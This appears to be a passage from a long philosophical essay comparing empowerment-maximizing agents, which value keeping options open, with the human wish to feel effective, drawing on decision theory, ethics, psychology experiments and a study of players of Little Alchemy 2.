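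A formula that describes an agent's choices needn't describe anything in the agent, so an empowerment maximizer that chooses as if it doesn't yet know which outcomes it will want need not care about any of them. Several sets of tastes may also fit the same choices. Ranking menus of up to three options by size also fits a person who is equally likely to have any of the six possible orders of preference, and who gets 3 points from a favourite, 2 from the next and 1 from the last. A menu of one is then worth 2 points on average, a menu of two 2.67 and a menu of three 3, so bigger menus again rank first. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, extended Kreps's analysis to a richer set of choices and identified a unique set of possible future tastes, which his model could not do. Even then, the result describes the agent's choices, and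 a program that counts reachable cells contains no beliefs about future tastes.

The two desires lead to different choices when the agent learns something about its future. If a reliable source says that the agent will never have any use for c, one that cares about its unknown goals will stop giving anything up to keep c available, while one that wants only options will give up as much as before. If the source says that the agent will never have a goal at all, the first agent will have no reason to prefer any menu to another, but the second will still prefer the biggest. The pole-balancing planner is like the second agent, since its program has no input for this information and its scores would stay the same.

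Salge and colleagues' corkscrew argument is that having options prepares one for needs that haven't arisen yet, which is the kind of reason Kreps gives for wanting options. It gives designers a reason to build an empowerment maximizer, but the agent they build needn't have that or any other reason to keep its options open.

### Forty kinds of white

Counting also rewards trivial differences. It ranks a choice among forty nearly identical white paints above a choice among a job, a house and a university place. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) surveys several repairs that economists have since proposed. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert treats options as points in space and looks at the range they span, so a new option between existing ones adds nothing. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu start with a judgement about which pairs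 of options are similar. They then count the fewest groups into which the menu can be sorted so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. If temperatures within one degree of each other count as similar, a heater with settings of 18, 19 and 20 degrees offers two groups, because 19 can join either neighbour but 18 and 20 can't share a group.

Empowerment already partly solves this problem, because it counts two outcomes as one if the agent's sensors can't tell them apart. But an agent with good eyesight will distinguish all forty whites. To merge them, a designer has to decide that the differences don't matter, and whether they matter depends on someone's purposes. A commuter doesn't care whether the bus is red or blue, but a photographer might. An agent that counts groups of similar options can still be indifferent about which option it gets, but the grouping depends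 on someone's view of which differences matter. A purely physical standard, such as a distance in centimetres, doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, so it can't exclude differences that nobody cares about.

An agent can consistently prefer the paint chart to the university place. The objection is that this preference is unintelligible, because nobody can see what would be good about having forty shades of white to choose from.

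### Arguments that the desire is empty

Aristotle raises a worry of this kind near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People make bridles for the sake of riding, and ride for the sake of winning wars. His argument runs:

1. People choose some things for the sake of others.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never end.
3. Nothing in an endless series would be worth wanting for itself, so desire would be empty and futile.
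4. So there must be something that people want for its own sake.

An option seems to be a clear example of something one wants for the sake of something else. An agent that wanted only options would then want means without wanting any end.

However, the argument allows the series to end in anything, so it can end in options if an agent wants them for their own sake. The argument does apply to an agent that values each position only for the value of the positions it leads to. Suppose such an agent gave every cell of a maze the average value of the cells within reach. If every cell can be reached from every other, the rule holds only if all cells have the same value. Whatever that value is, the agent would have no reason to go anywhere. Empowerment avoids this because it counts each distinguishable reading as one, regardless of what it leads to.

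Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a different argument in sermons he published in 1726. He was answering people who thought everyone ultimately wants only their own happiness. He held that happiness consists in getting the objects of particular desires. A meal makes a hungry man happy because he has an appetite for food, not for happiness. Someone with no particular desires would have nothing to be happy about, so the desire for happiness can't be a person's only desire.

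The same reasoning works against some ideas of freedom. Suppose freedom is the ability to get what one wants, and an agent wants only freedom. Then it wants to be able to get what it wants, which is to be able to get what it wants, and so on, so the want never gets any content. In a version of this from Foster's formal work, a menu is only as good as its best item, so if the agent is indifferent among all the items, every menu is equally good. Empowerment avoids this problem because it isn't defined by the agent's wants. An open cell gives the maze agent 2.32 bits whether or not it wants to be in any of the five cells it could reach. The measures of power over a family of goals, discussed earlier, avoid the problem for a similar reason, since they use goals that an agent might have rather than goals it actually has.

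Elizabeth Anscombe's challenge, from her 1957 book on intention, is harder to meet. She imagines someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If a person says that he wants something, others may ask what is desirable about it.
2. Some answers end the questioning. He might say that the thing is pleasant, or that having it suits a person of his position. She calls such an answer a "desirability characterization".
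3. If he insists that he just wants the mud and that nothing about it seems good to him in any way, others can't make sense of his claim to want it.

A person who wants only options seems to have the same difficulty. He says he wants a pen because he could write with it, but he also says he doesn't intend to write and will never want to.

One reply is that "I would be free to" can be a complete answer to why someone wants an option. John Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and who stays there gladly. If he found out that the door was locked, it would be understandable for him to want it opened, even if he had no intention of leaving. Foster describes Jill, a graduate who prefers civil engineering to any other career. In one version she can choose among many attractive careers, and in the other only civil engineering is open to her. She becomes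 an engineer in both, yet it seems reasonable to think that she was better off with the wider choice.

The political philosopher Ian Carter generalizes this point. He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value that doesn't consist only in the value of the particular things a person is free to do. Similarly, someone can be glad to have another hundred pounds without having anything in mind to buy. Carter allows that such value may be instrumental. For example, a society that can't foresee which freedoms will lead to progress has a reason to value freedom in general. This case resembles Kreps's diner and presupposes that someone will eventually want the results, so it gives no reason for an agent that will never have a goal to want freedom. For that agent, freedom would have to be good in itself, which Carter also regards as a possible form of non-specific value.

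The examples may be appealing partly because readers can imagine Locke's man or Jill changing their mind. He has a whole life outside the room, and she might have chosen differently. It is hard to imagine the open door without the possibility of a change of mind. The robot at the lamp panel is a better test, because there is nothing outside its options for anyone to sympathize with. If it could speak and said that it liked being able to make 1,024 patterns but didn't like any of them, many people would want to ask Anscombe's question again.

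But Anscombe's demand may not apply to the robot, because it concerns people, who can give reasons. She thought that the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and a cat that stalks a bird shows this sign without being able to say what is good about birds. So if she is right, the robot, like the cat, could want something without being able to justify wanting it. Anyone who follows Warren Quinn in denying that Radioman wants his radios on will think that desire requires more than trying to get something.

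The last argument comes from Bernard Reginster's 2006 interpretation of Friedrich Nietzsche's "will to power". On Reginster's reading, to want power is to want to overcome resistance. Resistance depends on what someone is trying to do. A locked door, for example, is an obstacle only to someone who wants to get through it. The will to power therefore could never be an agent's only desire.

An empowerment maximizer doesn't want power in this sense, because it gains nothing from resistance. A door that always opens when pushed gives it 1 bit of empowerment, while a stiff door that opens half the time gives it 0.32 bits, so it prefers the easy door. Reginster's argument does apply to an agent that wants to exercise control as Shepherd understands it, by making its behaviour match its intentions. That agent needs intentions about something. It could perhaps invent them, as golfers do. Golfers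 mostly wouldn't care where the ball was if they weren't playing, but during the game they do want it in the hole.

These arguments rule out several desires that resemble the maximizer's, including the desire to get whatever one wants when one wants nothing else, but they don't show that the maximizer's desire is impossible to understand. Anscombe's challenge comes closest to showing this, and the answer depends on whether being able to do something can seem good to a person who will certainly never want to do it.

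### The unopened bottle

Suppose an agent owns a corkscrew and one bottle of wine, and senses only whether the bottle is open. It can open the bottle or leave it alone, so it has two possible outcomes and an empowerment of 1 bit. Once the bottle is open, the agent cannot close it, so its empowerment is zero. An empowerment maximizer will therefore never open the bottle, because empowerment measures only potential influence and leaving options unused does not reduce it.

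Some options stay open after the agent uses them. In the maze, the agent can step out of a cell and back again, so it has no reason either to move or to stay put. The problem arises with choices that can't be undone, such as spending money, taking a job or eating a cake. Many of the things people care about most involve such choices.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that powerful AI systems should aim to raise people's empowerment instead of learning their detailed values. In the discussion below it, one reader repeats an objection he credits to Charlie Steiner, that an AI with this aim would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them, and to want this himself. Cannell replies that anyone who takes a long view favours saving and investing over spending. He adds that designers could make the AI care less about the distant future, so that it would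 give up some later options for more options now. This changes when the person has the options, but the person is still supposed to use them only to get more. Cannell also suggests relying on people's learned values for the short term, which in effect concedes that options aren't enough.

Aristotle noticed that merely having a capacity is a strange thing to aim at, since a man could have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would call him happy. Yet people do come to want things for their own sake that are useful only when used. John Stuart Mill's example was money, which many people want to possess more than they want to spend. Other people can understand misers, whose mistake seems to be that they have lost sight of what money is for.

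This criticism doesn't apply directly to the empowerment maximizer. The miser once wanted money for the sake of other things, so his hoarding defeats a purpose he used to have. An agent that never had another purpose has none to defeat, and it gets exactly what it wants by leaving the bottle closed. Calling this pointless judges the agent by the interests of people who want to drink what's in the bottle.

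Harry Frankfurt's work on final ends, the things a person wants for their own sake, allows a more precise criticism. Frankfurt agrees with Aristotle that without final ends nothing would be useful, since there would be nothing for it to be useful for. He adds that people need final ends partly because these give them something to do. Working towards an end can be valuable in itself, so it is a mistake to judge an end only by how good it would be to achieve it. A person whose only final end could be reached in an afternoon and then required nothing more would have an empty life, even if that end were worth achieving.

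The agent that walks to an open cell and stays there forever has a final end of this sort. That end made its steps towards the cell useful, but it soon leaves the agent with nothing to do. How serious this is depends on the environment. Ji and colleagues' agent in the Crafter game had to keep working to build up and maintain its possibilities. A maximizer would also stay busy in a world where options decay.

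Other designs avoid hoarding by rewarding agents for using their options. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to vary its path through possible actions and states as much as it can. In the version that counts only actions, an agent that picks evenly among five actions earns log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits at every step, while an agent that always stays put earns nothing. A maximum occupancy agent also avoids death and other traps, because they would end the variety. Kiefer argues that the appearance of purpose in such agents depends on a built-in requirement to survive. This agent would open the bottle sooner or later, but only because that is one of its available actions. Like the hoarder, it does not care what its options lead to.

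### Options with a goal

Most agents that keep their options open also want something else. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, modify the measure for this case. They count only the ways of acting that do well enough at a given task:

goal-directed empowerment at s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), provided that the expected value of the actions is at least Q̄

Q̄ is the standard of performance the designer requires in that state. Suppose the maze agent is in an open cell with a goal to the north-east, so that moving north and moving east both bring it closer. If the standard allows no wasted steps, only these two of its five actions qualify, and its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1. If the goal is due north, only one action qualifies and its empowerment is zero.

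They also define a policy that combines the task with the options that remain, using a weight µ. At µ = 0 the agent behaves like an ordinary empowerment maximizer, and at high values it takes the best route to the goal. In one small maze, the agent's two-step empowerment, averaged over the cells, was 1.93 bits with no goal and fell towards zero as µ rose.

Between these extremes, the agent sometimes stops short of its goal. In one experiment, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel with little room to manoeuvre, and the other routes were much longer. With µ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, with µ = 0.04 it stopped one cell into the tunnel, and with µ = 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. Stopping at the entrance is a milder version of the bottle case, because the agent could reach the goal but would have to give up some freedom to do so.

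Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that an agent can have reason to take a detour that keeps its options open because its goals may change. They tested this in a larger maze by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 runs, the agent that had gone around the tunnel did no worse than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. If the goal stays where it was, the detour only makes the route longer. In another experiment with two goals, the agent went up a corridor that led towards both and put off choosing between them for as long as it could.

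Goal-directed empowerment largely answers the charge of pointlessness, because the agent now has something to use its options for. Such "agents keep their empowerment to lose it at later stages". But this is Kreps's reason for liking flexibility, and the agent no longer wants options alone. It might want them only as a means to its goal, or also for their own sake. The weight µ sets how much the agent will give up for options, but doesn't determine why it wants them.

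### Goals for the sake of options

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) propose in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can "justify goals using empowerment". This reverses the usual view that options are good because of the goals they serve. Their agent has no reward function. For each possible goal, it computes a policy that maximizes the probability of achieving the goal without breaking certain constraints, such as not dying. It can then combine these policies into long plans.

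That leaves open which goals to pursue. Ringstrom's earlier work, on which the paper builds, answers by how much a plan would add to the agent's empowerment:

gain from a goal = empowerment after achieving it − empowerment before

Their example is a honey badger that has to drink to stay alive and needs a key to get through a door in the mountains. If it can reach 4 places without the key and 16 with it, fetching the key adds log₂ 16 − log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Drinking also preserves its options, because a badger that dies of thirst can't go anywhere. Such an agent doesn't have to hoard resources. It will use up its last match if the light shows it a way out of a cave, because it gains more options than it loses.

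This is the strongest case for treating options as a source of value, because it gives the agent reasons to do particular things without a list of rewards. It has two weaknesses. First, the gains depend on which states the designer includes, so a badger whose model contained the lamp panel might prefer the lamps to the key. Second, the agent gives up an option only to get more of them. The badger's actual task is to take honey and flowers to a friend, and if the visit would open up no new options, empowerment gives the badger no reason to go. The friend might help it later, which would give it a reason, but people also visit friends from whom they expect nothing.

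## How does this differ from the human wish to feel effective?

People like to have options, but they also like to use them. A toddler who finds a light switch may flip it twenty times, although she has no use for the light and nobody praises her. In *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), the psychologist Robert White called the motive behind such behaviour "effectance motivation", a drive to deal competently with one's surroundings. This drive sounds much like a wish for empowerment, but in many situations the two lead to different choices.

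### White's feeling of efficacy

White was replying to theories that traced motivation to a few basic drives. Drive theorists such as Clark Hull held that hunger, thirst, pain and sex push an animal to act, and that it rests once it has dealt with them. Psychoanalysts focused on sex and aggression. Neither group could easily explain why animals and children who are fed, safe and rested keep exploring and playing.

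White thought people have a lasting inclination to produce effects on their surroundings, which operates when nothing more urgent demands their attention. Playing in this way gradually makes them competent. Karl Groos had already written about children's "joy in being a cause", and Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) quote the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause". They say Woodworth anticipated White's view that hunger and the other drives often interrupt this activity rather than cause it.

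White called the reward for the activity a "feeling of efficacy", and Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) draw together what he wrote about it in 1959 and 1963. People get this feeling when they act and notice that something happens as a result. They don't need to have intended the result, since someone who is exploring can't know in advance what an action will do. But the results have to keep offering something new, and the motive fades once a situation has no more possibilities to discover.

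White treats competence as an ability, and the feeling of efficacy as what a person experiences when using and building it. Empowerment is closer to the ability, since it measures what an agent could do, but it also depends on the agent's surroundings. A pianist who walks away from her piano has less empowerment but the same skill.

### The need for competence

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on White's work to develop self-determination theory, a widely used theory of motivation. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) list three innate psychological needs. Competence is the need to be effective, autonomy the need to experience one's actions as one's own, and relatedness the need to feel connected to others. These are needs in the sense that people do badly without them, as plants do without water.

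People may have a need in this sense without aiming to satisfy it. Deci and Ryan say that children don't play in order to feel competent. A man who plays the piano in the evening wouldn't enjoy it if he couldn't master the piece or if someone forced him to play, but he plays for the music. Feeling competent is a condition of his enjoyment, and he need not desire it.

People pursue competence explicitly when they have felt ineffective for a long time. Deci and Ryan suspect that an unusually strong desire to be in control comes from unmet needs, much as an unusually strong desire for food may come from going hungry. They would see a person who sought control everywhere and nothing else, as an empowerment maximizer does, as someone who had been deprived of it.

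Psychologists in this tradition have described competence in several ways, and Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, distinguish four. They match each of them with reward signals from machine learning:

| Facet of competence | What the person notices | A matching reward for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their action has an effect, intended or not | Causing changes that lead to rarely visited states |
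| Skill use | They have a chance to use a skill, or are using one | Using skills whose results are easy to tell apart |
| Task performance | They do well at something they set out to do | Getting closer to a chosen goal |
| Capacity growth | They are getting better, or learning new skills | Improving at a task over time |

One might expect to find empowerment in the first row, but Lintunen and colleagues put a reward based on it in the second. Their example is a system called Variational Intrinsic Control, which picks a skill g, runs it from a starting state, and earns

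reward = log q(g | start, end) − log p(g | start)

This is the single-step reward described earlier with a skill in place of an action, so p is the probability of picking the skill and q is the probability the network afterwards assigns to that skill having been picked. Suppose the agent picks among eight skills equally often. If the final state always identifies the skill, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/8) = 3 bits. If two of the skills always finish in the same place, using either gives log₂ (1/2) − log₂ (1/8) = 2 bits. Like empowerment, this reward favours having many distinct skills, but the agent receives it only by using them.

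### Choices that separate the two motives

A child finds her garden covered in untouched snow. We can divide the garden into ten squares, each of which she can tread on or leave alone. If we count only the footprints, she can produce 2¹⁰ patterns, so she has 10 bits of empowerment over a long enough horizon. She can't undo a footprint, so after she has trodden on four squares only 2⁶ patterns remain possible, or 6 bits. An empowerment maximizer would stay at the edge, because each new square it trod on would reduce its empowerment. The child runs across the garden because she feels effective when she makes footprints.

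People can also feel more effective in a situation that gives them less control. Many popular video games respond to each tap with explosions, showers of coins and congratulations, a style designers call "juicy". Suppose one game offers five moves with clearly different results, and a second offers four, each of which also sets off the same burst of fireworks. Because the fireworks follow every move, they carry no information about which one the player made. The first game gives 2.32 bits of empowerment and the second gives 2, so a maximizer would choose the first. Plenty of people would choose the second because it makes them feel that they are doing more. If the maximizer has no such feeling, then on pleasure-based theories of desire it wants nothing at all.

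Difficulty matters too. A climber can spend her last day before retiring at either of two crags, each with four routes to four different ledges. She reaches her chosen ledge 95% of the time at the first crag and 50% of the time at the second. When she fails, she ends up on the ground, whichever route she took. Her empowerment, counting only attempts at the routes, is her chance of success times log₂ 4, so it is higher at the easier crag.

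The psychologist John Atkinson proposed in 1957 that people take more pride in a success the less likely it was. If p is the probability of success, the pride is proportional to 1 − p, and the expected pride is p × (1 − p). The third row of this table adds a much harder crag:

| Chance of reaching the ledge | Empowerment | Expected pride |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9 bits | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.25 |
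| 10% | 0.2 bits | 0.09 |

A climber who wants to feel effective in Atkinson's sense goes to the harder second crag, while an empowerment maximizer goes to the first. The example is set on her last day because a far-sighted maximizer might also train on hard rock if the practice would later bring more ledges within reach. The climber's preference partly resembles the will to power, understood as overcoming resistance. Similarly, Deci and Ryan hold that interest in an activity depends on an "optimal challenge", neither too easy nor too hard.

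But the human wish to feel effective doesn't always include a taste for challenge. Deterding and colleagues argue that the claim about optimal challenge is coherent only for some facets of competence, since a person could also feel competent after doing a very easy task well. In *Not Very Effective*, Ballou, Breitsohl and colleagues (2021) point to games such as *Clicker Heroes*, in which players click repeatedly on a stationary figure. Some players invent challenges for themselves, but many don't, and Ballou and colleagues suggest that those who don't may simply enjoy causing effects, which is close to what White described.

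A subtler difference is that people often want their success to come from their own skill as well as their own actions. Empowerment counts only the differences that the agent's own actions make, and Lintunen and colleagues note that an agent motivated by effectance must likewise be able to tell its own effects from other changes. Suppose an amateur carpenter can order any of 16 shelves from a website, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment, or build any of four herself, which gives her 2. Ordering counts because her click causes a shelf to arrive, so a maximizer would use the website, though she may well prefer to build one. Deci and Ryan report that praise increases people's interest in an activity only if they feel responsible for doing well.

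People also want things other than to feel effective. A musician might refuse to swap her piano for a synthesizer with a thousand extra sounds because she wants to hear a sonata she loves on a piano. Other needs can also weaken the wish to be effective even when the person's control stays the same. In early experiments by Deci, people who had been paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them. Payment doesn't change what a person can do with a puzzle, so it wouldn't affect an agent that cared only about what it could do. Deci and Ryan attribute the drop to reduced autonomy, because people working for money feel less like the source of their own actions. They cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in support but acknowledge that the finding is controversial.

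Finally, people get bored. The robot docked at the lamp panel has 10 bits of empowerment on both its first day and its thousandth, so it never has a reason to leave. A person would play with the lamps for an hour and then go to see what was in the next room, even if that room offered less. Changing the reward to favour using options wouldn't fix this by itself. Belikov points out that an agent with such a reward could stay in a small area with many reachable states and switch between them indefinitely.

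Lintunen and colleagues find a better match for White in a method called RIDE, whose reward is roughly

reward = size of the change the agent causes ÷ √(number of visits to the resulting state)

The method measures changes in features that the agent has learned it can affect. A change of size 1 earns 1 the first time the agent reaches the resulting state, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The agent would therefore earn less and less from switching the lamps, though the decline would take a while because there are 1,024 patterns. People sometimes stay interested in an activity much longer. A pianist does, perhaps because she keeps finding new pieces or new faults in her playing.

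### Being effective, thinking so, and enjoying it

The wish to feel effective is also ambiguous. It might be a wish to have an effect, to believe one has had an effect, or to enjoy having had one, much as the maximizer's desire might be for control, for a high estimate of it, or for a reward. Suppose Rosa writes to her council to ask for a pedestrian crossing. If the letter persuades the council but Rosa has moved away and never hears of it, she was effective without thinking so. If the council had already decided to build the crossing before her letter came, she may be proud of it although she had no effect. If the letter worked and she knows it did, she may still be too depressed to take any pleasure in it.

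White described both an urge to influence things and a feeling that comes from doing so. Deci and Ryan wrote in 2002 that competence is a felt sense of confidence and effectance, not an attained skill. Psychologists' questionnaires mostly ask for judgements, with items such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity". Deterding and colleagues observe that hardly any items ask whether the person's actions had noticeable effects.

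Effectance, mastery and enjoyment are also hard to separate with questionnaires. Ballou and colleagues tested an 11-item scale meant to measure effectance in video games, with statements such as "The game responded immediately to my inputs." Of their 467 participants, 237 played one of three browser games for four minutes, and the rest recalled a recent session. Among those who had just played, effectance scores correlated at 0.74 with mastery scores and 0.72 with enjoyment scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Among those who recalled a session, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.38. Ballou and colleagues advise against using the scale as it stands. The high correlations might mean that the experiences usually occur together in play, or only that the questions aren't precise enough to distinguish them.

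Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) describes gambling experiments in which people's judgement of their control differed from the control they had. Langer defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds warrant. She predicted that features of skilled activities, such as competition and choice, would make people overconfident even when the outcome was pure chance. In one study, people bought one-dollar lottery tickets, and some chose their own ticket while others took the one they were given. When asked before the draw how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

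Clark and Wohl (2021) describe Langer's sixth study, which varied people's involvement instead of their choice. One group learned the three numbers on their lottery tickets over successive days, and another learned all three on the day of purchase. On the day of the draw, she offered everyone the chance to swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second.

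Later researchers have had mixed success replicating these results. *The illusion of the illusion of control (2015)*, a blog post, cites four 1995 experiments in which Anton Kühberger and colleagues tried to replicate Langer's findings, and concludes that the effect is less robust than she had implied. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants and found that choosing seldom made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. When choosing seemed to have this effect without improving their chances, it was because some participants already believed that the identical options differed.

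A related experiment by Langer and Jane Roth has held up somewhat better. They had people predict coin tosses and arranged the results so that some had most of their wins early on. Those people rated their own ability to predict more highly. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment online. According to FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, the effect appeared again but was smaller than expected, and a second replication by the same group had mixed results.

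Even if all of Langer's results were secure, they would show that people can misjudge their control, not that they want to. Someone who keeps a worse ticket because she thinks it is luckier presumably wants to win the prize. She is mistaken, like the planner that preferred the room with painted doors. To find out whether people want the feeling of control itself, we have to consider someone who knows that the feeling would be false.

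### A machine for feeling effective

In a thought experiment Robert Nozick described in 1974, scientists can connect a person to an "experience machine" that supplies any experiences the person likes. While connected, the person believes that everything is really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect for life, partly because they want to do certain things and not only have the experience of doing them.

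We can restrict the machine to supplying only the feeling of efficacy. The retiring climber could sit in a chair at the foot of the crag, press a button, and feel exactly as she would on reaching the ledge. In one version the machine also makes her believe that she climbed, and in another she knows she is sitting in a chair. A person who wanted only the pleasure would accept either version, one who wanted to think herself effective would accept only the first, and one who wanted to be effective would decline both. Climbing is a better example than surgery because a surgeon who refused such a machine during an operation might be thinking only of the patient.

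Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result that the person could have produced. He thought people would refuse this as well, because they want to live their own lives rather than have a machine do it for them. The amateur carpenter's website is a limited result machine, and her preference for the workshop supports his view. But a result machine that obeyed its owner would be ideal for an empowerment maximizer, since it would make more outcomes depend on the owner's commands.

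Refusing Nozick's machine may reflect a dislike of change as much as a desire for real achievement. In a study reported in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already connected and asked whether they would stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, nearly half said they would. These people didn't necessarily care only about experience, since they may have been attached to the friends and projects they thought they had. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that everyone wants real efficacy and would not settle for the feeling of it.

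### Pressing keys that do something

Baruch Eitam, Patrick Kennedy and Tory Higgins tested the wish to have effects in experiments published in 2013. People pressed keys in response to shapes on a screen, and for some of them each press also produced a brief, trivial visual effect. These people responded faster than those whose presses had no such effect, even though it earned them nothing. The effect helped only when people could easily tell that they had caused it, and delaying it could remove the benefit.

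Karsh and Eitam (2015) asked people to press several keys in a random order. Some keys produced an effect more often than others, and people pressed those keys more often despite the instruction.

An empowerment maximizer would have no preference among the keys. All of them remain available whichever one it presses, so its empowerment after each press is the same. A fixed delay between press and flash also wouldn't reduce its empowerment if its horizon were long enough to include the flash. People's preference for effective keys therefore supports White's idea that they like *having* an effect, rather than the idea that they seek empowerment, and the delay shows that they need to recognize the effect as theirs.

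### An alchemy game

The most direct test of empowerment in people comes from a video game. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. They keep every element they make. There are 720 elements to find, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) work. The game gives no points or prizes.

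Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can lead to when combined with others. *Human* leads to 83 and *alien* to only one. This measure is a count of results rather than a channel capacity, but the two are related. Since players don't know the game's rules in advance, the researchers used neural networks to approximate what a person might guess from the words' meanings. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried, and estimated how much different considerations influenced the choice.

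Empowerment had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had seldom used. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves failed combinations on the screen, but the weight of empowerment stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for this. The weight might still have reflected something simpler, such as a wish to make combinations that work, so the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices with failed ones. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's actual rules, had a weight of only 0.08 in this test, though that was still well above zero.

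The study also included two smaller versions of the game with identical rules. One kept the familiar elements, while the other scrambled the pictures and gave everything a nonsense name. The 97 players with familiar elements gave empowerment a weight of 0.30. The 98 players with scrambled ones gave it a weight of −0.05, so the effect disappeared. The second group may still have wanted elements with many uses, but they couldn't pursue them because they had no way of guessing which elements those were.

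Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson tested language models on the same game and reported in 2025 that most chose elements mainly by how little they had used them, whereas people balanced this against empowerment. OpenAI's o1 found more elements than people did. The method measures a player's pattern of choices, whether or not the player wants anything.

People certainly want things, but the good fit doesn't show what they want. A player has a reason to make *human* early if they hope to discover as many elements as possible, because it leads to so many others, or if they are trying to make a particular thing and expect to need people for it. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players may have been setting themselves goals or trying to learn how the game works. In the two smaller versions, the researchers paid participants for each new element, so participants had a reason to want useful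 elements even if they didn't care about options.

Players were more likely to carry on after making an element with many uses, while recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop. This fits White's theory particularly well, since he would expect interest to last as long as the situation offers something new to try. But players who wanted options would also value such elements, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

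*Little Alchemy 2* can't easily separate the wish for open options from the pleasure of making things, because using an option never uses it up. Combining fire with earth leaves the player with both, plus lava, whereas a child can enjoy treading on fresh snow only by spoiling it. A better test would ask players to make one last element and then save a game they were sure they would never open again. A player who wanted open options for their own sake would still have a reason to make *human*, with its 83 further possibilities, while one who wanted the pleasure of making things would pick whichever element was more fun to make.
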